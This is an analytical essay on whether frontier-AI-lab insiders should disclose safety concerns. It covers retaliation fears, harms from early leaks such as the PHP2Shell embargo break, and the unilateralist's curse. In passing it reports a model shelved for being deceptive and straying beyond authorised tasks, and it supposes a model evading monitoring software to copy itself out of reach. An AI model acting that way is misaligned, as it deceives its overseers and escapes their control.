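Research depends on people telling each other about half-finished work and admitting mistakes. After an employee talks to the press, colleagues may become more careful around them, either because they feel betrayed or because they don't want to become suspects after the next leak. Managers can also leave the employee out of meetings or move them to a duller project without appearing to punish them. One insider quoted in AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" after using official channels. Such consequences are harder to prove than a dismissal, and a lawyer can do less about them.

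A safety researcher who loses access may also lose a chance to prevent harm. Someone who stays can argue for another test or object to a release date. If the company replaces that person with someone less careful, the public loses as well. Sumability's *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps as U.S. Policies Lag Behind* mentions employees who fear that speaking out would cost them their influence, but it is an undated summary of a news report and weak evidence of how common the worry is. The argument also depends on how much influence the person has. If the engineer who found the skipped test has asked three times for someone to run it and been ignored, that engineer has much less influence to protect by keeping quiet.

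### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what usually happens to people who report wrongdoing. Its cases are a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. They date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker recorded dozens of details about each case from interviews and news reports. Where the record was incomplete, they gave a range whose lower end counts only the clear cases.

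Between 17 and 20 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Six to nine lost their jobs unjustly, eight to eleven were harassed, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 13 to 17 and helped those of five to nine.

At least 26 of the 30 appeared to have some moral motive, although ten or more also bore a grudge and eight had a financial motive. Because motives were often mixed, evidence of a grudge doesn't show that a person was insincere, much less that the report was wrong. Half first reported inside their organisation and half outside it, but at least 25 eventually reported outside it. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

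These figures don't give the odds an engineer would face, because Beri and Baker's sample contains only successful and well-known cases, as they acknowledge. An employee whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem would probably never appear on a list of notable whistleblowers, while a dramatic firing makes inclusion more likely. This selection may also explain part of the shift towards outside recipients, because concerns that a company resolves internally seldom become famous. The sample also ends two years before the release of ChatGPT. It does show that severe retaliation happens in many industries, which is a good reason to prepare for it.

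### What insiders say they fear

AIWI has surveyed people inside the labs. It sent separate links for each company through its own network and later added a public call for responses. Koch described the results on The Cognitive Revolution while the survey was still running. About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge a risk, and more than 90 per cent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. All respondents doubted that the government would understand a report or act on it. Fifty-five per cent did not know about the internal reporting policy that their company claimed to have.

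Koch gave these percentages without saying how many people answered, so "all" could mean eight people or eighty. People who hear about a survey from a whistleblower group and trust it enough to reply may also distrust their employers more than most of their colleagues do. The findings are better evidence that certain worries exist than of how widespread they are. A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to staff at six named companies and includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report on it.

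Some people are afraid even to ask how reporting works. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, at least one former insider said managers automatically found out when someone took the company's training on internal whistleblowing.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan, a marketing agency, in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned being blacklisted and 40 per cent losing equity. But the survey covered AI workers in general, and it counted concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety. Someone who decided not to point out an exaggerated sales figure would count as silent, so the survey does not show that four in five frontier lab employees are hiding a danger. Research announced by the University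 of Manchester found that workplace culture keeps AI engineers from acting on ethical risks they recognise, but it did not focus on frontier labs either.

We have little direct evidence of what staff hold back from outside reviewers. The Federal Reserve study that Bostrom cites found that publishing transcripts discouraged dissent, which suggests that people speak less freely when outsiders will read their words. It is uncertain whether the same happens in a confidential interview with an evaluator. It might depend on whether the employee expects the company to learn who said what. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 warned of a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). Their prediction is plausible, but they have a stake in the dispute, and nobody has yet measured the effect.

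### Other reasons for staying silent

Fear is only one possible reason for an employee to stay silent. Beri and Baker looked for five things that might have discouraged people from blowing the whistle, but their sample included only people who did so anyway.

| Possible deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
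| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

The last row may understate how much loyalty matters. People who care deeply about their employer are probably less likely to become whistleblowers, so a sample of whistleblowers would miss most of them. Koch says that most of the insiders who might need help have a good relationship with their company, so seeking a whistleblower lawyer feels extreme to them.

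Employees may decide against reporting because they doubt anyone would act, as well as out of fear. Even perfect legal protection might not remove that doubt. Reports would need to go to someone who understands the subject and has the power to act on them.

Other employees are unsure whether they have found a problem. One of AIWI's respondents worried about turning a minor issue into a major crisis. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, insiders repeatedly asked how they could get an expert's view of a concern without revealing confidential information. Staying silent may be reasonable while the employee checks the facts.

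An employee may also stay silent because they believe that the lab, despite its faults, is safer than its rivals, and that a scandal would send its customers and best researchers to a more reckless company. Or they may fear that describing the danger would help someone exploit it. Neither Beri and Baker's categories nor the results Koch described isolate these reasons. They are also hard to separate from self-interest, because silence that protects a comparatively careful lab also protects the value of its shares, and an employee who owns $2 million of them may not know which consideration came first.

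A survey could give a better idea of how many employees stay silent out of fear by asking whether they would speak if their job, equity and visa were secure. Those who said yes would mostly be held back by fear, and those who said no could explain why. OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel vested equity was a rough test of this, since it removed one large financial threat from hundreds of people at once. Many of them have still not criticised the company in public. Some may distrust the promise or be bound by other agreements, and some may have nothing alarming to report.

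## What damage can an early leak do?

Disclosures can also hurt people who had no part in them, especially if the information gets out before anyone has dealt with the danger. Attackers may get a head start, rivals may copy what they read, and investors may trade on incomplete information. A manager who has broken the rules may learn of an investigation in time to delete the evidence. The company may respond to the leak by letting fewer of its own staff see safety information. The evidence for attackers getting a head start is recent and detailed, but evidence for the other four harms comes mostly from older cases, many of them outside AI.

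### How a head start works

Suppose a software maker learns of a flaw and plans to release a fix on day 30, but someone leaks the flaw on day 20. If attackers need ten days to build an attack, they will be ready on day 30, and customers who install the fix that day will be protected in time. If AI cuts the work to three days, attackers will be ready on day 23, and every customer will be exposed for the seven days before the fix. For a customer who updates at once, the number of unprotected days is the gap between the leak and the fix minus the time it takes to build the attack, or zero if building the attack takes longer than that gap.

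An early leak does more harm to customers who update late. For example, a hospital might install the fix on day 40, ten days after its release. Even without a leak, attackers can compare the old code with the new on day 30 and work out what changed. If they need three days, the hospital is exposed for seven days, from day 33. With a leak on day 20, it is exposed for seventeen days, from day 23. If they need ten days, the leak raises the hospital's exposure from zero to ten days. In both cases, the leak adds ten days of exposure.

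These sums assume that nobody else knew about the flaw. If attackers had found it on day 15, a leak on day 20 might help, because the maker could hurry the fix and customers could switch off vulnerable systems.

Three days is a cautious guess. WordPress, the website software, released an emergency patch on July 17, 2026, and attackers were using the flaw about 90 minutes later, according to RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*.

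### The PHP leak

The clearest recent example of a head start comes from PHP, a programming language that runs on roughly 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026, news of two critical flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, got out before the fixes were released. Under the right conditions, either flaw let a stranger run code on someone else's server without a password. In one, PHP could run out of memory while building a piece of data, leave it unfinished and later treat it as valid.

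PHP's developers had seen the first signs of that problem in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Every fix they considered had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team, which worked by consensus, could not choose one. Because nobody had found a practical way to attack the flaw, the work stalled for months at a time. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the developers, now calls this a structural failure. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, puts the delay at two years. For most of that period, the developers did not use the time that secrecy gave them to protect anyone.

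AI-assisted research ended the delay. On July 30, 2026, the security firm Calif began to audit PHP under an OpenAI programme. Krazit (2026) explains in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* that the programme gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. Calif reported a working attack twelve days after starting. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz found further ways to exploit it.

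The developers then had to fix the flaws without revealing them. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how they publish PHP as source code, which most servers receive through distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat. Each distributor needed time to prepare its own version, so close to 100 vendors worked under an embargo, an agreement to keep the flaws secret until a set time. Web firewall makers used the same period to prepare rules to protect sites that were slow to update.

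The leak began with a hint on Friday, October 16, when one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that distributes secure software, that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard gave a frontier model a basic prompt to look for serious flaws in PHP and found the same problem, according to its chief executive, Dan Lorenc. The researcher had apparently shared no technical details. As the security specialist Katie Moussouris writes in *PHP2Shell* (2026), "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands." Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, and lab employees who think a vague remark is safe could create the same hazard.

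Some attackers may have already known about the flaws. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon detected an attempt to exploit them on October 17. The attackers could have stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

The public leak came at about 15:00 UTC on October 20, when the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. One of the people who posted them, a user of the forum Hacker News, later apologised. The user had wanted to warn people who update PHP monthly and did not know about the embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

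The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to October 21, while distributors were still preparing their packages. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video of an attack. That evening, about seven hours after the leak and sixteen hours before the fix, a server received the first request that looked like an attempt to use the flaws, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). The server was one of the security company's decoys, which attackers could not break into, so the request is evidence only of an attempt. OffSeq counted nine addresses making such attempts in the first 48 hours.

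Chainguard then published packages containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on October 21, more than six hours before everyone else. A skilled reader could have used them to work out the flaw. Lorenc said several security vendors had confirmed attacks and that the rules allowed an early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only people probing for a way in. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with the Foundation, arguing that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it. Amazon's detection makes Lorenc's worry more reasonable, though it doesn't show that anyone had broken into a server.

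Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline on October 21 (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. In Britain, 32 government services went down, mostly as a precaution (Dowling, 2026, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*). This harmed ordinary people who needed those services. It is hard to say how much of the disruption the leak caused, because some owners would have shut their sites anyway while they installed the fix.

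Reports of what attackers did next seem to conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) describes mass activity soon after the patches came out. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reported on October 30 that the embargo had largely held and the expected wave of mass hacks had not arrived. Both can be right if a great many attempts failed. Some attackers did succeed, compromising 24 firewalls and reaching a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026), which connects them to China. They could have worked from the published patch, the leak or knowledge they already had.

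In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) attributes one of them to an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. The rush caused by the leak is probably not to blame, because the team had been working on the fix since August and the leak took away only a day.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a real emergency or mass hysteria. The flaws were serious, but the damage from the leak itself looks more modest. About 23 hours passed between the first public hint and the fix, and for most of that time attackers had little more than catalogue numbers and a video to work from. Attackers could then study the fix itself in Chainguard's packages, and any as fast as those who hit WordPress could have had an attack ready almost five hours before the official release. Anyone who had been attacking since October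 17 lost a day because the fix came sooner. The distributors and developers had to hurry, and some sites probably closed earlier than they would have.

The outcome also depended on luck. Whittaker points out that the two flaws were hard to exploit. That probably held most attackers back, but the next flaw might be easier to exploit.

### Rivals copy

In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within about a week someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Outside developers soon built their own versions. Meta bore any commercial loss, but versions without safeguards could also have harmed other people. Meta released the weights of the next LLaMA itself that July, so it can't have seen the copying as a lasting disaster.

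News articles give competitors much less. On September 1, 2026, The Information reported on the training technique behind OpenAI's Astra. The three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed deny being the source. If rivals had been looking for the same technique, OpenAI may have lost some of its lead, and dangerous abilities may reach other companies' models sooner. Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether that happened, because a lab that used the report has no reason to admit it, and a lab that soon announces something similar may have been working on it for a year.

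How much the public gained from the report depends on the technique. If the technique makes a model harder to monitor or control, people outside OpenAI have a strong interest in knowing about it. If it only makes the model better at its work, the report was mostly useful to competitors, investors and curious readers.

The case for publishing is stronger with GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

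A competitor could have used that news to time a launch or win over a customer. But the news didn't reveal how to build the model, and OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November, so any commercial harm was probably brief. The public learned that a leading lab had built a model it judged unfit to release, and roughly why. It also learned that OpenAI had held back a product because of a safety test, which is evidence in the company's favour.

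### Markets move on partial facts

In late March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left draft material about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a data store that anyone could search. The leak was accidental, and Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing system. The draft described the model as far ahead of others at cybersecurity tasks and warned of the risks.

Shares in several cybersecurity companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, fell the next day. Investors apparently feared that such a model would make these companies' products less useful, although one day's fall is hard to attribute to any single cause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it would restrict the model and give selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among its partners. Anyone who had sold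 their shares because of the draft did so without knowing this.

Shareholders of other companies, who had no connection with Anthropic, may have lost money. Share prices did fall, but whether that was harm is debatable, because a price that falls on true information may simply be more accurate. Attackers gained little from the draft, since they could read about the model's abilities but could not use the model. The public got less than two weeks' extra notice of a capability that many people responsible for computer systems needed to prepare for.

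When a lab is private, only a limited group can trade its shares, and only at intervals. Once the shares are publicly traded, a leaked test result can move the price within minutes, and the people who lose money may include pension savers who have never heard of the test. The employee's position also changes, because someone who knows that a flagship model has failed a safety test and sells shares before the public finds out may be guilty of insider trading. Someone who passes the news to a friend who sells may also be guilty.

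The US Supreme Court held in *Dirks v. SEC* (1983) that motive matters in such cases. Ronald Secrist, a former officer of the insurance company Equity Funding, told a financial analyst, Raymond Dirks, that the company had vastly overstated its assets. Dirks investigated and urged the Wall Street Journal to write about the fraud, but the paper at first declined. He also discussed the fraud with clients, who sold more than $16 million of the company's securities. In two weeks the share price fell from $26 to less than $15. The court ruled for Dirks because Secrist had wanted to expose a fraud and had gained nothing for himself.

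The people who bought from Dirks's clients during those two weeks still lost money. They would have been better off if everyone had heard the news at the same time. That is an argument against telling only a few investors about a concern, and to some extent it favours a public statement over a private tip.

Outsiders also have more reason to want the truth when a lab is publicly traded. If the lab tells investors that it tests every model before use, but an engineer knows that one wasn't tested, the statement may mislead people deciding whether to buy shares. The company could then face questions from the securities regulator as well as from safety officials. Its lawyers may respond by letting fewer employees see important test results, since anyone who sees them could trade on them or pass them on.

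### An investigation is spoiled

An early story can warn the people under investigation. They may delete messages, agree on a version of events or pressure a witness. In the case of the skipped test, a colleague who read the story could run the test late and describe the missing record as a filing error. This harms the people the investigation would have protected, and may also harm an innocent colleague who can no longer prove what happened.

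There is good evidence that people destroy documents when they expect an inquiry. In October 2001, staff at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded large quantities of papers about their client Enron as the US securities regulator began asking questions. The Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction because of faulty jury instructions, but the shredding was not in doubt. The staff had not learned of the inquiry from a whistleblower's leak, though, so the case shows only that people who are warned of an inquiry may destroy evidence.

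The False Claims Act, the US law on fraud against the government, guards against early leaks by requiring a private person who sues under it to file the complaint in secret. The complaint stays sealed for at least 60 days, which lets the Justice Department investigate before the defendant finds out.

For frontier labs, the case that early leaks do this harm so far rests mainly on argument, and it has limits. A leak can't spoil an investigation if nobody was going to start one. Reporting a concern to a manager can also warn the wrong person, with fewer people watching what happens next. And publicity sometimes brings in evidence. Boeing employees each knew part of the story, and if one had spoken publicly, the others might have recognised the pattern and come forward. The objection to leaking early is therefore strongest when a capable investigator is already at work or likely to begin soon.

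### The company restricts what its own staff may know

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave regulators and the press thousands of internal documents she had copied. That October, Facebook told staff it would make some internal discussion groups private to limit leaks, The New York Times reported. These included groups that worked on platform safety and protecting elections, so the restriction affected some of the people whose job was to find the kind of problem Haugen had described.

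The evidence about frontier labs is less direct. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly tightened its internal security. While the company was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss the project in shared offices only with colleagues cleared for it. The newspaper linked the wider crackdown to fears of foreign spying and to OpenAI's belief that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models. Leaks to journalists may have added to the pressure, but they weren't the main reason given. OpenAI's reported use of ChatGPT to trace the sources of news stories is a clearer response to leaks, although it involves monitoring staff rather than restricting what they can read.

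Security justifies restricting some things. Hardly anyone needs a copy of the weights, and letting every employee download them would be reckless. There is a stronger case for sharing test results and incident reports, because people outside the responsible team may be the ones who notice that something is missing. The engineer found the gap only because the log was open to people who had not run the test.

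As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose 400 employees can read the log, and each independently has a 1 in 200 chance of noticing the missing test and asking about it. The chance that at least one does so is about 87 per cent. If the lab limits access to 40 people after a leak, the chance falls to 18 per cent. The lab could make up for the loss by assigning two people to check the log every week, but if it doesn't, the next missing test is much more likely to go unnoticed.

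When a lab responds to a leak by restricting internal information, the first people harmed are colleagues who did not leak anything, because they lose information they need for their work. Users and the public may be harmed later if a problem goes uncaught. The company has more control over this harm than over the others a leak can do, since managers decide how to respond. To protect its secrets and still catch mistakes, a lab could restrict access to the training code but keep the list of completed safety tests open to all staff.

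## Should each insider decide alone what to reveal?

Giving 400 people access to a test log makes it more likely that someone will notice a missing test. It also lets any one of them tell a newspaper, even if the other 399 think that would be a mistake. The person who speaks will usually be the one who most favors disclosure, perhaps because they have misjudged it.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, coined the term "unilateralist's curse" for the tendency of a harmful action to be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning people can take it alone. One possible example is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed that scientists elsewhere had noticed too, and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he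 decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

### Five careful people and a bad idea

Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants what is best for the world and that each person can act without the others. Each person separately estimates how much good the action would do. These estimates contain random, independent errors and are as likely to be too high as too low. The result is the same whoever acts.

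Suppose five engineers know about a safety problem and each is wondering whether to tell the press. We can score the disclosure as positive if it would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm than good. The true score is −1, but each engineer can only estimate it. Their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates will fall between −2 and 0.

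An engineer speaks if their estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. The chance of that is 16 per cent, so an engineer who was the only one to know would rightly stay silent 84 per cent of the time. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 per cent, which leaves a 58 per cent chance that at least one goes to the press. If at least three of the five had to favour disclosure, the chance of it would be only 3 per cent.

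The problem gets worse as the group grows. With twenty engineers, the chance that somebody speaks is 97 per cent, although each is as careful as before. Disclosure depends on the highest estimate in the group, and that tends to get further above the truth as more people make independent estimates, even though the average tends to get closer to it.

### Talk, discount or defer

The obvious remedy is for the five engineers to discuss what they know. The one who favours disclosure may learn something that changes their mind, or may change everyone else's. But insiders may not know who else has the information, and if it is hazardous, sharing it even for discussion could cause the harm they want to avoid. People can also still disagree after seeing the same facts.

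Insiders who can't talk to each other can still discount their own judgement. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. An insider can likewise ask how likely they are to be right if everyone else who knows the information has decided to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the discount should be when harmful and useful disclosures are equally common and most have a value close to zero. With two insiders, each should disclose only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1, which cuts the chance that someone makes a disclosure worth −1 from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The chance that someone makes a disclosure worth +1 drops only from almost 100 per cent to 94 per cent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on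 LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every group, because people who know they are fallible act more cautiously.

Few people could do that calculation about a real secret. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that people "comply in action, defy in thought," keeping their own opinions but letting the group decide what to do. Even letting the tallest person decide would lift the curse, because only one person's error would then matter. They prefer to follow existing laws and customs where these settle who decides, or to hold a majority vote. Where a vote is impossible, an insider should act only if they think a majority would agree. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. Scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February.

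All these remedies serve the paper's principle of conformity, which is that people who face such a decision should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse.

Sometimes an insider can rely on others to catch a mistake. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages of testing will check for dangers. Similarly, if an engineer asks a manager about a missing safety test, the manager may find the record before anyone else hears of the concern. A journalist may also catch an error before publication, but a post on X becomes public without any such check.

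Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has no such safeguards, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He names future AI as an example of all three. He also applies the warning to large technology companies, which can release a product to huge numbers of people at once. If five labs can each build a dangerous model, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release its model. An insider at that lab who decides alone to warn the public might be trying to stop a release that the lab decided on alone.

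### What fear does to the sums

Unlike the five engineers in the example, who lose nothing by speaking, real employees can lose their jobs, shares and visas. They may therefore keep quiet even when they think disclosure would do some good.

Suppose the true score is +1, but fear of retaliation makes each engineer wait for an estimate above 2. Each engineer again needs an error of more than +1 to speak, which again has a 16 per cent chance of happening. There is a 58 per cent chance that at least one of the five speaks, but only a 3 per cent chance that three or more are willing to. The table compares several rules for a harmful disclosure worth −1 and a useful one worth +1.

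| Who must favour disclosure | Chance that the harmful one gets out | Chance that the useful one gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 58% | Over 99% |
| One person chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five | Under 0.1% | 42% |
| Any one of five, each waiting for an estimate above 2 | Under 1% | 58% |
| At least three of five, each waiting for an estimate above 2 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

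Fear can therefore offset the curse, or even overcorrect for it. In this example, it prevents the harmful disclosure almost entirely, but it also prevents the useful one more than four times in ten. If a majority of the frightened insiders had to agree, the useful disclosure would almost never happen.

Consensus is a poor rule even when nobody is afraid. If all five must agree, any one of them can block a useful disclosure by underestimating its value, and at least one does so 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse and compare it to a veto in the United Nations Security Council.

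They also concede that their principle would do harm in a group that already discourages people from acting alone. If the frightened engineers read the paper and each raised their threshold from 2 to 3, the chance that anyone makes the useful disclosure would fall from 58 to 11 per cent.

Some critics think most groups already restrain people who would act alone. zachfreitasgroff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people may unconsciously conform by about the right amount, in which case a deliberate effort to conform would make less sense. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that loyalty, lawsuits and lost promotions already hold dissenters back, and that the benefits of acting alone usually far exceed the harms. It still supports caution in areas such as weapons technology. Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks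 have often brought about progress, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could still be a real problem where nothing else restrains people.

Whether frontier labs leak too much or too little depends on how far fear has raised insiders' threshold for disclosing, compared with how badly they misjudge disclosures. Nobody has measured either. Surveys and dismissals show that lab employees have reasons to be afraid, but not whether a typical employee waits for an estimate of 0.5 or 5 before disclosing.

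Fear also affects some people more than others. Suppose four of the five engineers still wait for an estimate above 2, while the fifth has sold their shares, has another job lined up and will speak at anything above zero. The harmful disclosure then gets out 16 per cent of the time and the useful one 92 per cent. This is better than if none or all of them were afraid, but it comes close to letting the fifth engineer decide for the group. That has the same weakness as letting the tallest person decide, because the person with the least to lose may not have the best judgement.

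### How real insiders differ from the five engineers

**Shared errors.** Employees of the same lab read the same documents and listen to the same experts. Suppose all five engineers have read an alarming memo that omits an important fact, and it raises each of their estimates by 1. The chance that at least one of them makes the harmful disclosure rises from 58 per cent to 97 per cent. A majority vote now gives little protection, since the chance that three or more favour disclosure is 50 per cent. A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a similar point about people who all take their opinions from one guru. If thirty engineers think a model is safe because the head of safety said so, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the head of safety's opinion.

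**Selection and pay.** People who think a lab is reckless are less likely to join it and more likely to leave. Those who stay own shares that might lose value in a scandal. If these influences lower everyone's estimate by 2, the effect on a useful disclosure is the same as when fear raised the threshold to 2. Somebody speaks 58 per cent of the time, and a majority is in favour 3 per cent of the time. But the remedy is different, because frightened engineers might admit in an anonymous poll that the public ought to know, whereas engineers whose judgement has shifted would sincerely vote no.

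Correcting that kind of bias requires asking someone outside the company. Bostrom and colleagues consider this possibility in discussing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read them would presumably have voted against releasing them, but many outsiders might have voted in favour. Arguably, everyone a decision affects should count in such a vote, even an imaginary one. For an AI lab, that could mean most of the public, who can't vote on a secret they don't know, so an insider has to guess what they would want.

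Two engineers can agree on every fact and still disagree about disclosure because one of them wants AI to advance faster. Averaging their estimates would produce a compromise between their values without correcting any error. Another commenter on the same post argues that the Pentagon Papers don't fit the model, because most of the people who chose not to leak them had taken part in what the papers revealed. A vote on disclosure among the managers who skipped a safety test would have the same problem.

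Secrecy may prevent the engineers from discussing the matter at all. Asking a colleague whether the press should know spreads the concern and makes the person asking a suspect if a story appears later. Imagining how colleagues would vote is safer, but people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. An information escrow keeps a report sealed until a condition is met, such as a second person filing a matching report. It could show two insiders that they agree without exposing either of them at the outset.

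An engineer who stays silent today can usually speak later but can't take back a published secret, which is a good reason to wait when waiting would do little harm. The reason is much weaker if the lab is about to give an untested model control of the lab's own systems, because tomorrow may be too late to prevent the harm. The engineer should compare the permanent effects of speaking and of staying silent. Publishing a method for evading the monitoring software would be permanent, as would letting a model use the same method to copy itself somewhere out of reach. Telling the public only that the test is missing would also be hard to take back, but if the claim were wrong, the lab could release the record showing that the test was done.

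Of these differences, shared alarm makes a bad disclosure more likely, while pay and fear make a good one less likely. An insider could reasonably treat the curse as a reason to ask who else knows about the problem and why they have kept quiet. If twenty colleagues have independently studied the problem and think it harmless, their silence is strong evidence that it is. Their silence is weak evidence if they never noticed the problem, or if they are keeping quiet until their shares vest.

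### The right to warn

Insiders argued publicly about who should make these decisions in June 2024, after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements. The thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* included seven who gave their names and six who did not. All four of the current OpenAI employees were anonymous. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they concentrate on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

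1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with someone's vested financial benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let people raise such concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
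4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle caused the most trouble. The signatories accepted conditions on it: people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should use it first. Until then, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public."

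In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the signatories, says that the third principle covers confidential information other than trade secrets and intellectual property, while the fourth covers all confidential information related to a concern. In his example of good practice, a company promises to answer anonymous reports within 30 days. An employee, Eve, waits 30 days, hears nothing, and tells a reporter as little confidential information as she can. In his example of bad practice, she ignores the process and posts a rant that includes intellectual property.

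### Achiam's objection

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied to the signatories in a thread on X, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #8*. Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections should exist in some form, but warned that disclosing confidential information from a frontier lab could be "outright dangerous", however good the intentions. He thought the letter amounted to "carte blanche" for safety staff to reveal whatever they personally thought the public should know. He called that "obviously crazy" and said it would have been enough to ask for protection for discussing risks without revealing confidential material.

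He also said that lab employees had long been free to voice worries about AI in public, with their leaders' support, on the understanding that nobody shared confidential information. If safety researchers reserved the right to break that rule, he argued, product teams would stop trusting them and stop inviting them to meetings. Safety staff would then know of fewer dangers, though the public might hear more about the ones they did know of.

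Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that this did not have to happen. Colleagues had sought out her ethical concerns about launches they knew she might delay or stop, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that a company can welcome objections, but weaker evidence about leaks, since a product manager may welcome someone who argues in a meeting and still avoid someone who might make the discussion public.

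Jacob Hilton, who had signed the letter, pointed out that an employee who sees a lab break a voluntary safety commitment may have nobody to tell except the lab. He asked for protection for people who disclose "responsibly", which is narrower than the licence Achiam described. Mowshowitz said that Saunders and another signatory, Daniel Ziegler, saw the letter's main purpose as getting companies to create a procedure that people would use. The possibility of public disclosure would give companies a reason to create one.

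Achiam overstated how much freedom the letter would give. A company with a working process could still punish Eve for her rant. But individuals would have to judge whether the process is adequate and whether it has failed. Thirty days without an answer is a clear test. If the company answers on day 29 that it investigated and found no problem, some employees will accept that and others will call it a failure. The most dissatisfied can then go to the press, so the curse still applies at that stage.

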